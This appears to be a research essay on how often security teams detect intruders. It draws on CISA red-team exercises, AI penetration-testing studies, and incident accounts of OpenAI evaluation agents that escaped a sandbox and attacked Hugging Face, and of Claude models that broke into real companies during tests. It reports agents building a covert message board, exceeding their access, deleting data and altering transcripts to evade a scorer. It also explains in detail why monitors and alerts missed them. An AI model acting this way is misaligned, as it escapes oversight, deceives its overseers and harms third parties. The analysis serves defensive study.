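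PIVOT, a newer test designed by the British testing company SE Labs, comes somewhat closer. It follows complete attacks and distinguishes products that stop the intruder from those that raise an alert while the intruder carries on. Poireault reports that SE Labs' chief executive cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for tougher testing. However, PIVOT's testers are people imitating known attackers, and the results are not due until January 2027. Until then, the closest evidence on attackers who respond to setbacks comes from red-team exercises.

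## How often do security teams catch a red team?

In a red-team exercise, skilled people try to reach a goal inside a working network, and when a defence stops them they look for another way. The exercise tests people as well as tools. Almost none of the defenders know it is under way, so an alert helps only if an analyst reads it, works out what it means and tells someone.

### How an unannounced exercise works

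Suppose the freight company hires a red team. The head of IT and one colleague agree with the attackers on which systems they may enter, what they must not damage and when they have to stop. They tell nobody in the SOC. A few weeks later, an analyst finds an unfamiliar program on a laptop and reports an incident. The head of IT privately asks the red team whether the program is theirs, a check called deconfliction. If it is, the SOC has caught the red team. Otherwise, the company has a real intruder and needs to know quickly.

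Trusted agents are the insiders who know about a red team exercise. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) describes an exercise in which the trusted agents and the agency's red team agreed on the outline. In the first of two phases, the team tried to get in, stay in and avoid detection. In the second, it deliberately did conspicuous things to see whether anyone would respond.

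A red team usually learns that defenders have caught it when it receives a deconfliction request or loses access to a machine. If neither happens, it assumes nobody has noticed. This can be wrong, because an employee may see something odd and never report it to the SOC.

### Three months at an infrastructure company

The exercise in the 2023 advisory ran for three months in 2022 at the request of a large critical-infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States. The red team found no easy way in through the organisation's more than three million internet addresses, and it could not crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts (accounts used by programs) that it tried. It got in by sending a few employees phishing emails that tricked them into running a program.

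From there, the team spread to several sites, looking for a way into two sensitive business systems. It reached neither. A login prompt requiring a second proof of identity blocked it from one, and it ran out of time before trying its plan for the other. But throughout this hidden phase, it received no deconfliction request or other sign that the organisation had caught it.

The organisation was good at keeping attackers out but much worse at noticing one inside, which CISA blames on insufficient monitoring of both its machines and its network. CISA lists ten kinds of risky activity that gave defenders a chance to detect the red team, including accounts that behaved unusually and workstations that made odd connections to outside servers. The organisation also failed to monitor the system it used to manage employees' devices, and the team used that system to take control of workstations across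 the network.

### Five months at a federal agency

In 2023, CISA ran a longer exercise against a large civilian agency of the US government, under a programme called SILENTSHIELD. The exercise lasted about eight months, according to an advisory CISA published in July 2024, and the last three were a joint effort to improve the agency's defences. The red team got in through a web server the agency had not updated and, separately, by phishing. It gained control of the agency's entire Windows network and then crossed into a partner organisation's network.

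After reaching its first goals, the team tried without success to attract the defenders' attention by imitating a wider range of attackers, many of them less skilled. Five months in, the red team told the SOC what it had been doing. Until then, the agency had made no deconfliction requests and had not seemed to be investigating.

Some of the agency's tools and staff had detected signs of the red team, though. The EDR software quarantined several of the team's programs, including the one in the first phishing email, but reading EDR alerts was not always part of the security staff's daily routine. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour on the servers, but the SOC never heard about it. The red team could see the administrators searching, so it moved its foothold and carried on. The tools failed to flag other signs as abnormal, including 8 GB of continuous traffic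 that a bug in one of the team's programs produced in a single afternoon.

The agency had telemetry, alerts and even an investigation, but the investigators did not recognise an intrusion and the staff responsible for spotting one were unaware of their work. Better sensors alone would not have solved this. The dwell time was at most five months, since that period includes the red team's search for a way in. We can't say how much longer it would have been, because it ended only when the red team revealed itself.

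CISA attributes much of the failure to how the agency had spread its technical staff across separate teams with different tools. The SOC could not quickly change a detection rule without going through those teams. Many rules also targeted particular known tools. The defenders were used to catching the agency's internal red team, and CISA's team, which had different habits, got past nearly all of their detections. After identifying one of CISA's programs, the defenders wrote a rule that found several similar ones but missed the six other toolkits CISA's team was using.

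An AI agent would also be a newcomer, so defenders whose rules describe how past attackers worked could miss it even if it makes no effort to hide.

### What changed after a tip-off

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes an exercise of about three months at another critical-infrastructure organisation, where the defenders did much better after some help.

The red team began with phishing emails to 13 people. One recipient ran the attached programs, but a security product that the team did not know about blocked them and raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then got in through a hidden control program that it found on a web server. Someone had left the program there, probably during an earlier, authorised search for weaknesses. Because a real attacker could easily have done the same, CISA sent the organisation an official warning about the server.

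The warning prompted a search, and a week after taking the website off the public internet, the defenders realized that someone had used it to reach the internal network and declared an incident. Over several weeks they removed the red team from Linux machines until it had a foothold on only four. They also discovered that someone had taken over an important management server, because they compared logins against a baseline and noticed an administrator's key in use on many machines at unusual times and for unusually long periods.

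The defenders did much worse on the organisation's Windows machines. About two weeks after getting in, the red team had taken over a server that controlled logins for the whole Windows network, and the defenders missed most of what followed. CISA says they were not watching for unusual use of accounts or the login system. A group of older machines had no EDR, and the red team stayed on those undetected for the whole exercise.

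This case is hard to score. The defenders could find a skilled intruder once they were looking, but they started looking because the attacker's own agency told them about a vulnerability. Without that warning, the outcome on the Linux machines might have resembled the one at the federal agency. But real defenders also get warnings from police, researchers and software makers, and a warning about one server may be enough to expose an intruder on fifty others.

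The organisation's managers also contributed to the failure, because they had accepted the risk of running outdated software on the web server after security staff reported it. In a real attack, the organisation would have had to shut down the management server once it found the intruder there, which would have stopped hundreds of other systems from working.

### When the red team tried to attract attention

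In both exercises at infrastructure organisations, CISA's team ended by taking 13 actions it expected defenders to notice, such as creating administrator accounts, sending out a gigabyte of invented sensitive data and running fake ransomware. The table sorts the reported reactions by whether people or only software responded.

| Reaction | 2022 exercise | Exercise published in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
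| Staff or users noticed and acted | 2 | 4 |
| Only an automatic defence acted | 1 | 4 |
| No reported detection of the action | 10 | 5 |

The summary of the 2023 advisory says the organisation did not detect the red team even when the team tried to provoke a response, but the advisory's list of results includes a few defensive responses. An attempt to map the whole network was cut short, and the organisation isolated the machine responsible and sent it for forensic examination. Antivirus software also removed a well-known malicious file, and four users reported the fake ransomware.

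In the later exercise, the team created a new account with power over the whole Windows network, and no alert appeared because the organisation's rule for detecting this was switched off. After the trusted agents and the red team discovered the lapse, the organisation switched the rule on, the team repeated the action and the alert appeared. In the theft test, a defence probably blocked the first attempt to send out the data, but a second attempt succeeded. The defenders noticed the theft, but by the time they cut off the machine and the outside address it had contacted, hours later, the data had already gone.

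Neither organisation reported noticing when the team used a powerful administrator account to spread from machine to machine. The freight company's intruder used the backup account in much the same way.

In the later exercise, only two of nine affected users reported fake ransomware, even though it is about as obvious as an attack can be. Five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and went on working. The security staff still found every affected machine from the two reports, which suggests that a company needs only a few alert employees if they know whom to tell.

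These counts are rough. In the later exercise, the red team could not see everything the defenders did, and no neutral observers recorded the defenders' responses.

### Results from larger programmes

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has assessed military networks for years. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 16 assessments during military exercises in one year, six long-running red-team campaigns, and 12 cooperative events, some of which had attackers and defenders working together. The military commands received classified results, but some of the public observations are relevant to detection.

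Several results are encouraging. Navy ships with an embedded cyber-defence team and standard procedures reported more incidents when red teams attacked them. In an exercise with the command responsible for US nuclear forces, the assessors saw measurable improvement in defence, especially in combining sensor data from several networks, the kind of correlation the freight company's analyst lacked. But DOT&E also often found gaps in how units reported and responded to incidents, and it specifically mentions deficiencies in ships' reports. The ships may have reported more incidents simply because they faced more attacks, and they may still have missed most of what the red teams did.

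An earlier DOT&E report, on the 2022 fiscal year, says that years of the office's work bear out the assumption that adversaries have already breached the department's networks. This is stronger evidence about how often attackers get in than about how often anyone notices them, although an organisation that noticed every breach quickly would have less need to assume that attackers were already inside.

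British financial regulators run a programme called CBEST. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* says that testers attack the live systems of institutions important enough to affect the whole financial system, partly to assess how well those institutions detect and respond to attacks. The *2025 CBEST thematic* pools findings from banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets' infrastructure, so they depend less on one unusually good or bad defender than the findings in CISA's advisories do.

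A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the programme's purpose as helping regulators and firms identify and fix vulnerabilities. An exercise with that aim can succeed even when the defenders do badly, and it doesn't need to measure how often they catch the red team. The same is true of CISA's exercises, which exist mainly to teach the defenders.

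### How far to trust the results

The SOC did not find the red team without help in any of CISA's three hidden phases, but three is a small sample. If SOCs caught half of all such teams, they would still miss three in a row one time in eight (0.5³), provided the exercises were independent and CISA had picked them at random.

CISA almost certainly did not choose at random which red-team assessments to publish. According to The Record's *CISA red-teamed a 'large critical infrastructure organization' and didn't get caught*, the 2023 advisory was the agency's first on such an assessment. An exercise in which the SOC caught the team on the second day would teach other organisations less about what to fix, so defenders may have done worse in the published cases than they do on average. However, CISA also says that in most of its engagements, published or not, the team gains access to the system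 that controls Windows accounts and logins, and that it is "rare to find network defenders" who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively. CISA gives no figure, but its remark makes it unlikely that defenders easily won many of the unpublished exercises.

The choice of targets could bias the results in either direction. The two infrastructure organisations asked for their exercises, and an organisation that volunteers for an attack probably takes security more seriously than most. CISA describes the 2022 organisation as having a "mature cyber posture", and it already commissioned regular tests of its own. But all three organisations were important and probably complicated, with older systems and many separate teams. A small company with fewer machines might notice unusual activity more easily, if it had someone monitoring them.

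CISA's red team imitates the hackers of hostile states, so it is probably harder to catch than an ordinary ransomware gang, though it may be easier to catch than the best state hackers. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments*, from the 2019 fiscal year, describes a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and state attackers, and warns that weak imitations could give commanders false confidence. DOT&E's report on 2022 describes persistent shortages of red-team staff and resources. For 2023, DOT&E reported more realistic exercises in several commands, but said that these exercises need even more red-team resources.

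Detection also depends on how long the red team has. Another DOT&E report contrasts exercises of one or two weeks with long campaigns, which give red teams time for quieter reconnaissance. A rushed team has to take more risks, so a SOC that catches it in a ten-day exercise might miss the same team if it had six months.

The rules of an exercise can help the defenders. At the federal agency, CISA's team did not delete logs. Unlike a real intruder, it also reported dangerous vulnerabilities as soon as it had used them. The agency still took more than two weeks to install the update for its web server after such a report, and it never investigated the server thoroughly.

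Other rules work against the defenders. In the exercise published in November 2024, the defenders kept removing the intruders so persistently that the trusted agents and the red team eventually agreed that the defenders should stop and only report what they saw. This let the exercise continue, but we can learn little from the red team's later successes about whether the defenders could have driven it out. Red teams also have to avoid causing serious damage, so defenders never see the most obvious sign of an attack, which is that the business stops working.

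These biases do not cancel out neatly, but I don't expect them to overturn the main result for patient, skilled human attackers. A large organisation with EDR and a SOC can miss such an attacker for months, often partly because nobody reads the alerts. How often this happens is much less certain, because the three detailed failures are poor evidence about rates, though they are good evidence about causes.

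### When the attacker is an AI agent

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a university's live computer-science networks, which had real users and about 8,000 machines. The task was to find vulnerabilities and, where possible, show that they could be exploited. The researchers' own system, ARTEMIS, uses one or more AI models to direct a changing set of helper agents. The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 reports, of which 82% were valid, and scored higher than nine of the ten professionals.

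The study does not measure whether defenders would have noticed the agents, because the university's IT staff knew about the test in advance. One of them watched the network's logs while the agents worked, and a researcher watched the agents, ready to stop them. When the university's defences flagged an action that they would normally have blocked, the IT staff approved it by hand. A successful intrusion under these conditions shows that an agent can find its way through a network, but not that it could have done so against staff trying to stop it.

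The approvals show that at least some of the testers' actions were visible enough to set off the defences, though the professionals, the agents or both could have triggered them. To find out which, researchers would need to count the flagged actions separately for each tester. Lin and colleagues list adding defensive tools, such as a SIEM, to their records as future work.

Even a count of that kind would need careful interpretation, because nobody in the study had a reason to avoid detection. The scoring rewarded difficult and serious vulnerabilities and did not penalize setting off an alarm. ARTEMIS ran up to eight helpers at once, and about three on average, starting a new one whenever a scan turned up something interesting. The professionals could not follow several leads in this way, and one noted a vulnerable server but never went back to it. The same agent might behave differently if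 it were instructed to avoid attention, or if a defender locked its account after its first few attempts.

The university also differed from the organisations that CISA attacked. It required intrusion detection, advanced EDR and central logging only on systems it rated as moderate or high risk. The testers all started with a student's account and had about ten working hours, while CISA's team spent months inside. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login when the website had rejected the password and sent it back to the login page. But the models behind ARTEMIS date from 2025, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what a late-2026 agent would get wrong.

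The AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step intrusion took place on a weakly defended network, so it can't replace a test against working defenders. A fair test would look more like a CISA exercise, with an AI agent in place of the red team, a SOC that doesn't know about it, and human trusted agents who record every deconfliction request. Ideally, a human red team would also attack a similar organisation under the same rules. Without that comparison, if the SOC missed the AI agent, it would be hard to tell whether such agents are difficult to notice or whether that SOC would miss any intruder.

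Agents would make such tests much cheaper to repeat. The better version of ARTEMIS cost $944 to run for 16 hours, so 20 runs would cost less than $20,000, not counting the people who supervise them. If SOCs caught the agent in ten of the 20 runs, the 50% detection rate would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, which is far narrower than three exercises could give. The runs would have to be at different organisations, because a SOC that had just caught one agent would be watching for the next.

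## How were the agents that attacked Hugging Face noticed?

Something close to that test happened by accident in July 2026, when a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face with no person directing them and no warning to its security team. The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from an evaluation of their hacking skills, so both companies had a chance to notice them. Hugging Face caught them in less than three days. OpenAI, which was running the agents on its own computers, took eleven days after the escape to notice anything wrong and another day to work out that Hugging Face was a victim.

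The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether agents can exploit particular weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. The agents could fetch software packages from an internal store called Artifactory. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, and later found a way through it to the internet.

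Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The date the intrusion ended comes from Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarized in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Staff see agents using a message board and reaching the internet | |
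| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory | |
| 27 June | An alert leads to an investigation; the test continues | |
| 4–5 July | Artifactory fails, and responders discover the compromise | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11 July | | Agents run commands on live systems |
| 13 July | | The security team cuts off the agents |
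| 16 July | | The company announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert leads to a new investigation | |
| 20 July | Staff connect their agents to the intrusion | Staff confirm that the stolen credentials match |

### A weekend inside Hugging Face

The agents got in on a Saturday by publishing a malicious dataset on Hugging Face's site. When the company's systems processed it, they exposed some of their credentials. Later that day, the agents were running commands on those systems. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one data-processing program to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one.

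noze dates the agents' last recorded action to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. It times several of the agents' moves to the minute, but gives no time for the first alert or for the first human response. A remark in Hugging Face's first statement narrows down the answer. The company published it on Thursday 16 July and wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". That points to Monday, or possibly Sunday, depending on when the writer thinks a week begins.

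If staff discovered the intrusion on Monday, the dwell time was between about 28 and 62 hours. The lower figure runs from 19:53 on Saturday, by which time the agents had full control of one machine, to just after midnight on Monday, the earliest that staff could have discovered them that day. The upper figure runs from the first minute of Saturday to the last recorded action. Either would be shorter than the median of nine days in Mandiant's cases where victims found the intruder themselves.

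But it was slow compared with the agents. In its replay of the attack, Hugging Face counts 17,613 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Going by noze's daily figures, the agents had completed 71% of these by midnight on Saturday and 94% by midnight on Sunday. They had administrator-level access at 22:43 on Saturday, so cutting them off at midnight would have been too late to prevent that. But they stole much of the private data on Sunday and Monday, so a response that night could still have prevented a good part of the harm.

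The weekend probably delayed that response. Hugging Face says that the agents moved through its clusters "over a weekend", and that it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The company would have had little reason to announce this if its weekend alerts had worked. According to TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a secondary account, the company's AI security tools connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team.

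The weekend mattered because the alerts had too low a priority to page anyone. On a weekday, an analyst may reach a low-priority alert in the queue by lunchtime, but at a weekend it may wait until Monday.

### Why the alerts did not raise an alarm

Hugging Face had records of the attack, and its tools were producing alerts. According to noze, several layers of its security produced signals, including the SIEM and software that watches programs as they run. Evron reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that these alerts had the wrong "criticality level". Evron had hosted a briefing where the company's staff described the attack to several hundred security leaders. Recording and alerting therefore worked, and the failure came at the next step, investigation.

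The priorities were wrong because the tools rated each event separately. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that the agents' early probing produced low-confidence signals, each below the threshold for passing it to a person. The SANS writer helped to produce the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem on the incident, which Hugging Face's team reviewed. Suppose a system scores each alert from 0 to 100 and phones the on-call engineer at 80. Ten thousand alerts that each score 20 will never trigger a call unless something combines them and scores the result. Lowering the threshold to 20 would catch them, but harmless activity would then trigger calls every night.

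The number of events made them harder to connect. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that most of the agents' actions failed and "went nowhere". Simulated attacks had not settled whether persisting after a failure helps an agent or exposes it. In this attack it did both, because the failed attempts left plenty of evidence but defenders had to pick out the important attempts from among thousands of others. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as "hidden inside the noise".

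Grouping similar actions only partly reduces the work of reviewing them. Hugging Face sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 groups. An analyst working nonstop and spending one minute on each group would need about 105 hours, nearly as long as the 108-hour campaign. The investigators had already separated the attack from the rest of the company's traffic, but an analyst working during the attack would also have had to sort through the normal activity of a large public website.

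However, Hugging Face did not have a chance to notice all 17,600 actions. About 4,900 of them took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents entered its live systems, and many of those were on a third party's computers, where the agents had set up a base. The sensors on Hugging Face's live systems could therefore have recorded at most about 12,700 actions.

The agents also broke very little, so no failure forced anyone to investigate. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a test mode that reports what the command would do without running it. The employee thought the agents were fairly cautiously mapping out what they could do.

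The accounts disagree about whether Hugging Face's tools connected the signals during the attack. noze says that nothing connected them while the attack was running. TechTrenches says that the AI tools did connect them but alerted nobody. The company's own statement says that language models sorted through its telemetry to separate likely attacks from daily noise, and that the combined signals "flagged the compromise". All three accounts could be roughly right if the tools connected the signals late, or connected them early but gave the result too low a priority.

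Hugging Face needed better detection software if its tools could not connect the signals until Monday, but only a rule to phone someone about such a finding if they had connected them by Saturday night. The company's announcement about paging staff on any day of the week suggests that a failure to alert staff was at least part of the problem.

How much credit the AI deserves is also uncertain. As an AI company, Hugging Face has good reason to present the episode as AI catching AI. Its statement does not compare the AI triage with ordinary correlation rules, and one success doesn't show how many false alarms the system raises in a normal month. Still, the company found the intruder itself, and SANS confirms that it had detected the attack, contained it and begun to investigate before OpenAI got in touch about its agents.

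Hugging Face has a stronger case that AI is useful after an attack has been discovered. It says that, once it had found a model that would do the work, AI agents analysed the attackers' log in hours, when the job would usually take days. The attacking agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators later found in them. A detection rule looking for readable text would therefore have missed most of what the logs contained.

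By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, partly from the intruder's behavior. It did not know which model was involved or who had been running it.

### Three warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's first chance to notice had come seven weeks earlier. On 8 May, during training, an agent working on a spreadsheet needed files from the internet, which it was not allowed to access. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. From 13 May, other agents found such notes and began to reply, creating a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

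Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using this board and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The telemetry was good enough to show the problem without waiting for an intrusion. But OpenAI says that in early July, while incident responders were dealing with a more serious compromise, the board's existence and the messages' significance were "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incidents. Either nobody had told those leaders about the May sighting, or they had heard about it in a form that made it sound unimportant.

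In May, staff had noticed odd behaviour, but it was not recognised as an incident and the right people did not know about it. Similarly, system administrators at the federal agency that CISA attacked had spent weeks looking into strange activity without the SOC knowing.

That may have been OpenAI's most consequential missed chance, because the model behind most of the later attack was still being trained. OpenAI says the message board and the unintended internet access were available during that training. It found that training had rewarded some improvised communication between agents, and that the more serious kinds rose sharply as training went on. Closing the board in May might have changed how the model behaved in July, as well as what it could reach, but the model could have learned the same habit elsewhere.

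The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find out which services respond. The day before, agents taking the ExploitGym test had exploited a weakness in Artifactory to give themselves administrator rights, and one had created an account that would let them back in. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and discovered that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

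The system had recorded the activity and raised an alert, and people had investigated it on a Saturday and correctly identified the source. But once again, the activity was not recognized as an incident. The responders knew what the agents were doing and judged it acceptable, even though using a software store to get into other parts of a network would seem to meet the US standards institute's definition of an incident.

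A possible explanation is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack things, so a port sweep by one of them looks much less alarming than one from a computer in the accounts department. OpenAI does not give this as the reason. The freight company's staff could similarly have dismissed an intruder by mistaking it for one of their own agents, though at OpenAI the agents really were its own. The responders knew whom to ask about the activity because they knew where it came from, but they could not tell from its source whether it was safe.

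The agents already had administrator rights when the alert came, and that decision let them keep those rights for another eight days. During that time they installed additions to Artifactory that let them run their own commands on it, and they used the message board to share credentials and results.

The agents then accidentally revealed themselves by using Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found the agents' account, their unauthorised storage areas and the additions they had installed. This was nine days after the agents first gained administrator rights. The responders might have taken longer to find them if the agents had used Artifactory less.

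On 5 July, people recognised a serious compromise and took the damaged copy of Artifactory offline the same day. They also revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's developer. The hacking tests restarted on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and they then got round OpenAI's network controls through a different, previously unknown weakness.

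So the failure was in the response. The responders repaired the software, but the agents that had attacked it went back to work in much the same conditions, with the same impossible tasks. Because the leaders did not understand the message board, they could not have known that the agents would look for another version if one was blocked. On 8 July, the agents built a new message board using a different feature of Artifactory.

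OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The important alerts are easy to pick out months later, but by 5 July, OpenAI staff had already investigated activity by the same group of agents twice in nine days, and the second investigation had found a much more serious problem than the first. That was a good reason to find out what the agents were doing before restarting the tests, even for a laboratory that runs vast numbers of tests and must see plenty of harmless odd behaviour.

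All three alerts in OpenAI's account reached staff on weekends (Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July), and people investigated each time. A company that answers alerts promptly every day may still let an intruder carry on if responders don't know what their colleagues have already seen.

### How OpenAI found out

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls stopped an agent that was trying to reach the internet, but the agent found a way round them. The blocked attempt did not lead anyone to discover the escape. Over the next ten days, agents collected other people's credentials from public websites, attacked Hugging Face and stored what they had taken in an account on an outside storage service.

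OpenAI got another chance to notice on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its network. Hugging Face thought the attackers' software resembled a tool for security research. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests ten days earlier, and agents in previous runs had reached the internet without permission.

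That was a failure to connect evidence held by two organisations. Hugging Face later told OpenAI that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory had appeared in its investigation. It isn't clear when its investigators found the address. If they had it by 17 July, then Hugging Face already had the attackers' address when it was in contact with OpenAI, whose agents were the attackers. Hugging Face could have made the connection by asking OpenAI whether it was the intruder, but companies don't normally ask a worried customer that.

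On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual requests from accounts connected to Artifactory. Agents had broken out of a container (an isolated space for running a program), taken control of the machine running it and begun to spread. In a separate test, agents using another unreleased model had found keys and code that the earlier attackers had left in Artifactory, and used them to gain administrator access again.

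The alert that led OpenAI to its escaped agents was about this later activity on OpenAI's own network, not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before. Without that activity, OpenAI would have had to learn of the escape some other way. Hugging Face's investigators would probably have discovered it eventually by following the Artifactory address, but that might have taken some time.

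Responders acted quickly once they were looking. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for the message board. CISA's red team had also created administrator accounts when it wanted defenders to notice it.

Responders made the connection to Hugging Face later that day, when they found its credentials among the files on the outside storage service. They asked the company to replace them, but Hugging Face had already replaced two while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI announced this publicly on 21 July.

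Both discoveries count as internal detection, even though OpenAI's staff found only an intrusion into OpenAI on their own. They needed the victim's help to establish that the agents had attacked anyone else.

The incident also weakens the assumption that the owner of escaped agents is well placed to raise the alarm. OpenAI had access to the agents' reasoning, commands and messages, far more than any victim could see, and it had strong reasons to stop them. Hugging Face still noticed about six days earlier. An owner's records are useful only if somebody reads them, and in this case most of the reading happened after the attack.

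OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack. One of them, auto-review, has a second model check an agent's riskier actions before they happen. OpenAI tested it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every case tested. This is encouraging, but the test was preliminary, and OpenAI chose the records knowing that they contained an attack. How often auto-review would interrupt harmless research matters just as much, because people ignore a system that raises too many false alarms, as SOC analysts do with noisy rules. An alert also doesn't stop an attack by itself. In June, OpenAI's staff had an alert and an accurate explanation of it, and let the agents continue. Auto-review can at least block an action without waiting for a person to decide.

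### What outside investigators could check

The fullest independent evidence about the agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

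They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them used the board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Over the whole period, the agents averaged roughly 14,000 messages and files a day. An overload had exposed the agents on 4 July, and OpenAI had repaired the system only days before this traffic began. Even so, the traffic did not lead anyone to discover what the agents were doing until the attack was over.

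The scale of the attack helps explain why Hugging Face had trouble correlating the agents' actions. The 17,600 recovered actions average about 25 for each of the 700 agents. The split must have been very uneven, since OpenAI traces the main line of attack to one instance of its research model, and some agents may never have touched Hugging Face's systems directly. Even so, many of the agents probably did little that would have stood out on its own.

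The attack was already fading when Hugging Face's security team cut the agents off. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish, and that the attack began to wind down. By noze's figures, the agents took 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. They were still getting into the company's private code on 13 July, but an attack at its 11 July strength would have been a harder test of the response.

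According to METR, the agents looked for ways to alter their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would read them and disqualify cheats. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look in places as if it had run a different command, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different records, but their statements are hard to reconcile fully. If an agent can change the record of what it did, its transcript is less reliable than it looks, and a defender does better to compare it with logs kept somewhere the agent cannot reach.

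OpenAI found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers. They were hiding from a scorer, yet the people running the test did not notice them for eleven days. An agent hiding from the security team would presumably go unnoticed for at least as long, but this case is otherwise a poor guide to how long it might last.

METR discloses several limits on its investigation. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except in the places it marks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often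 unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of the attacking agents' activity.

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, which is the most important limit on using its findings to establish who noticed what. The May sighting and the 19 July alert both fell outside the period METR covered. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or try to confirm its contents.

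The dates of the attack are better supported than the dates of the warnings. METR worked from OpenAI's records and Hugging Face from its own reconstruction of the attack, and both found that activity peaked on 11 July. Matching credentials also link the two sets of evidence. But OpenAI is the only source for what its staff saw in May, what the on-call team knew on 27 June and why the tests resumed on 7 July. Much of this account embarrasses the company, so it is unlikely to be invented. Omissions are harder to rule out, such as an earlier alert that nobody investigated or has since thought to look for.

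## Who noticed the other known agent intrusions?

After OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether its own models had done anything similar and found that they had. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found among 141,006 test runs, in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation during a security test. In August, the company found a fourth, which had happened in January. It has not reported that any of the four victims noticed.

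### Four break-ins during security tests

Irregular built all four tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The models count as autonomous agents because nobody directed their individual steps, although they had not broken out of anything.

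One of the fictional companies had almost the same name as a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model also downloaded users' email addresses, copied chat histories and deleted an account. It found that others had been there before it, because the user list contained accounts such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left them. An employee reading the list might have wondered about those accounts, but a made-up address in a public application's user list would not cause much alarm.

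Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes that all of them belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database. PyPI's own security systems removed the package within an hour, but this did not expose the break-in, and the security company apparently did not notice it either. Anthropic reports no other reaction by an outside defence in any of the four incidents.

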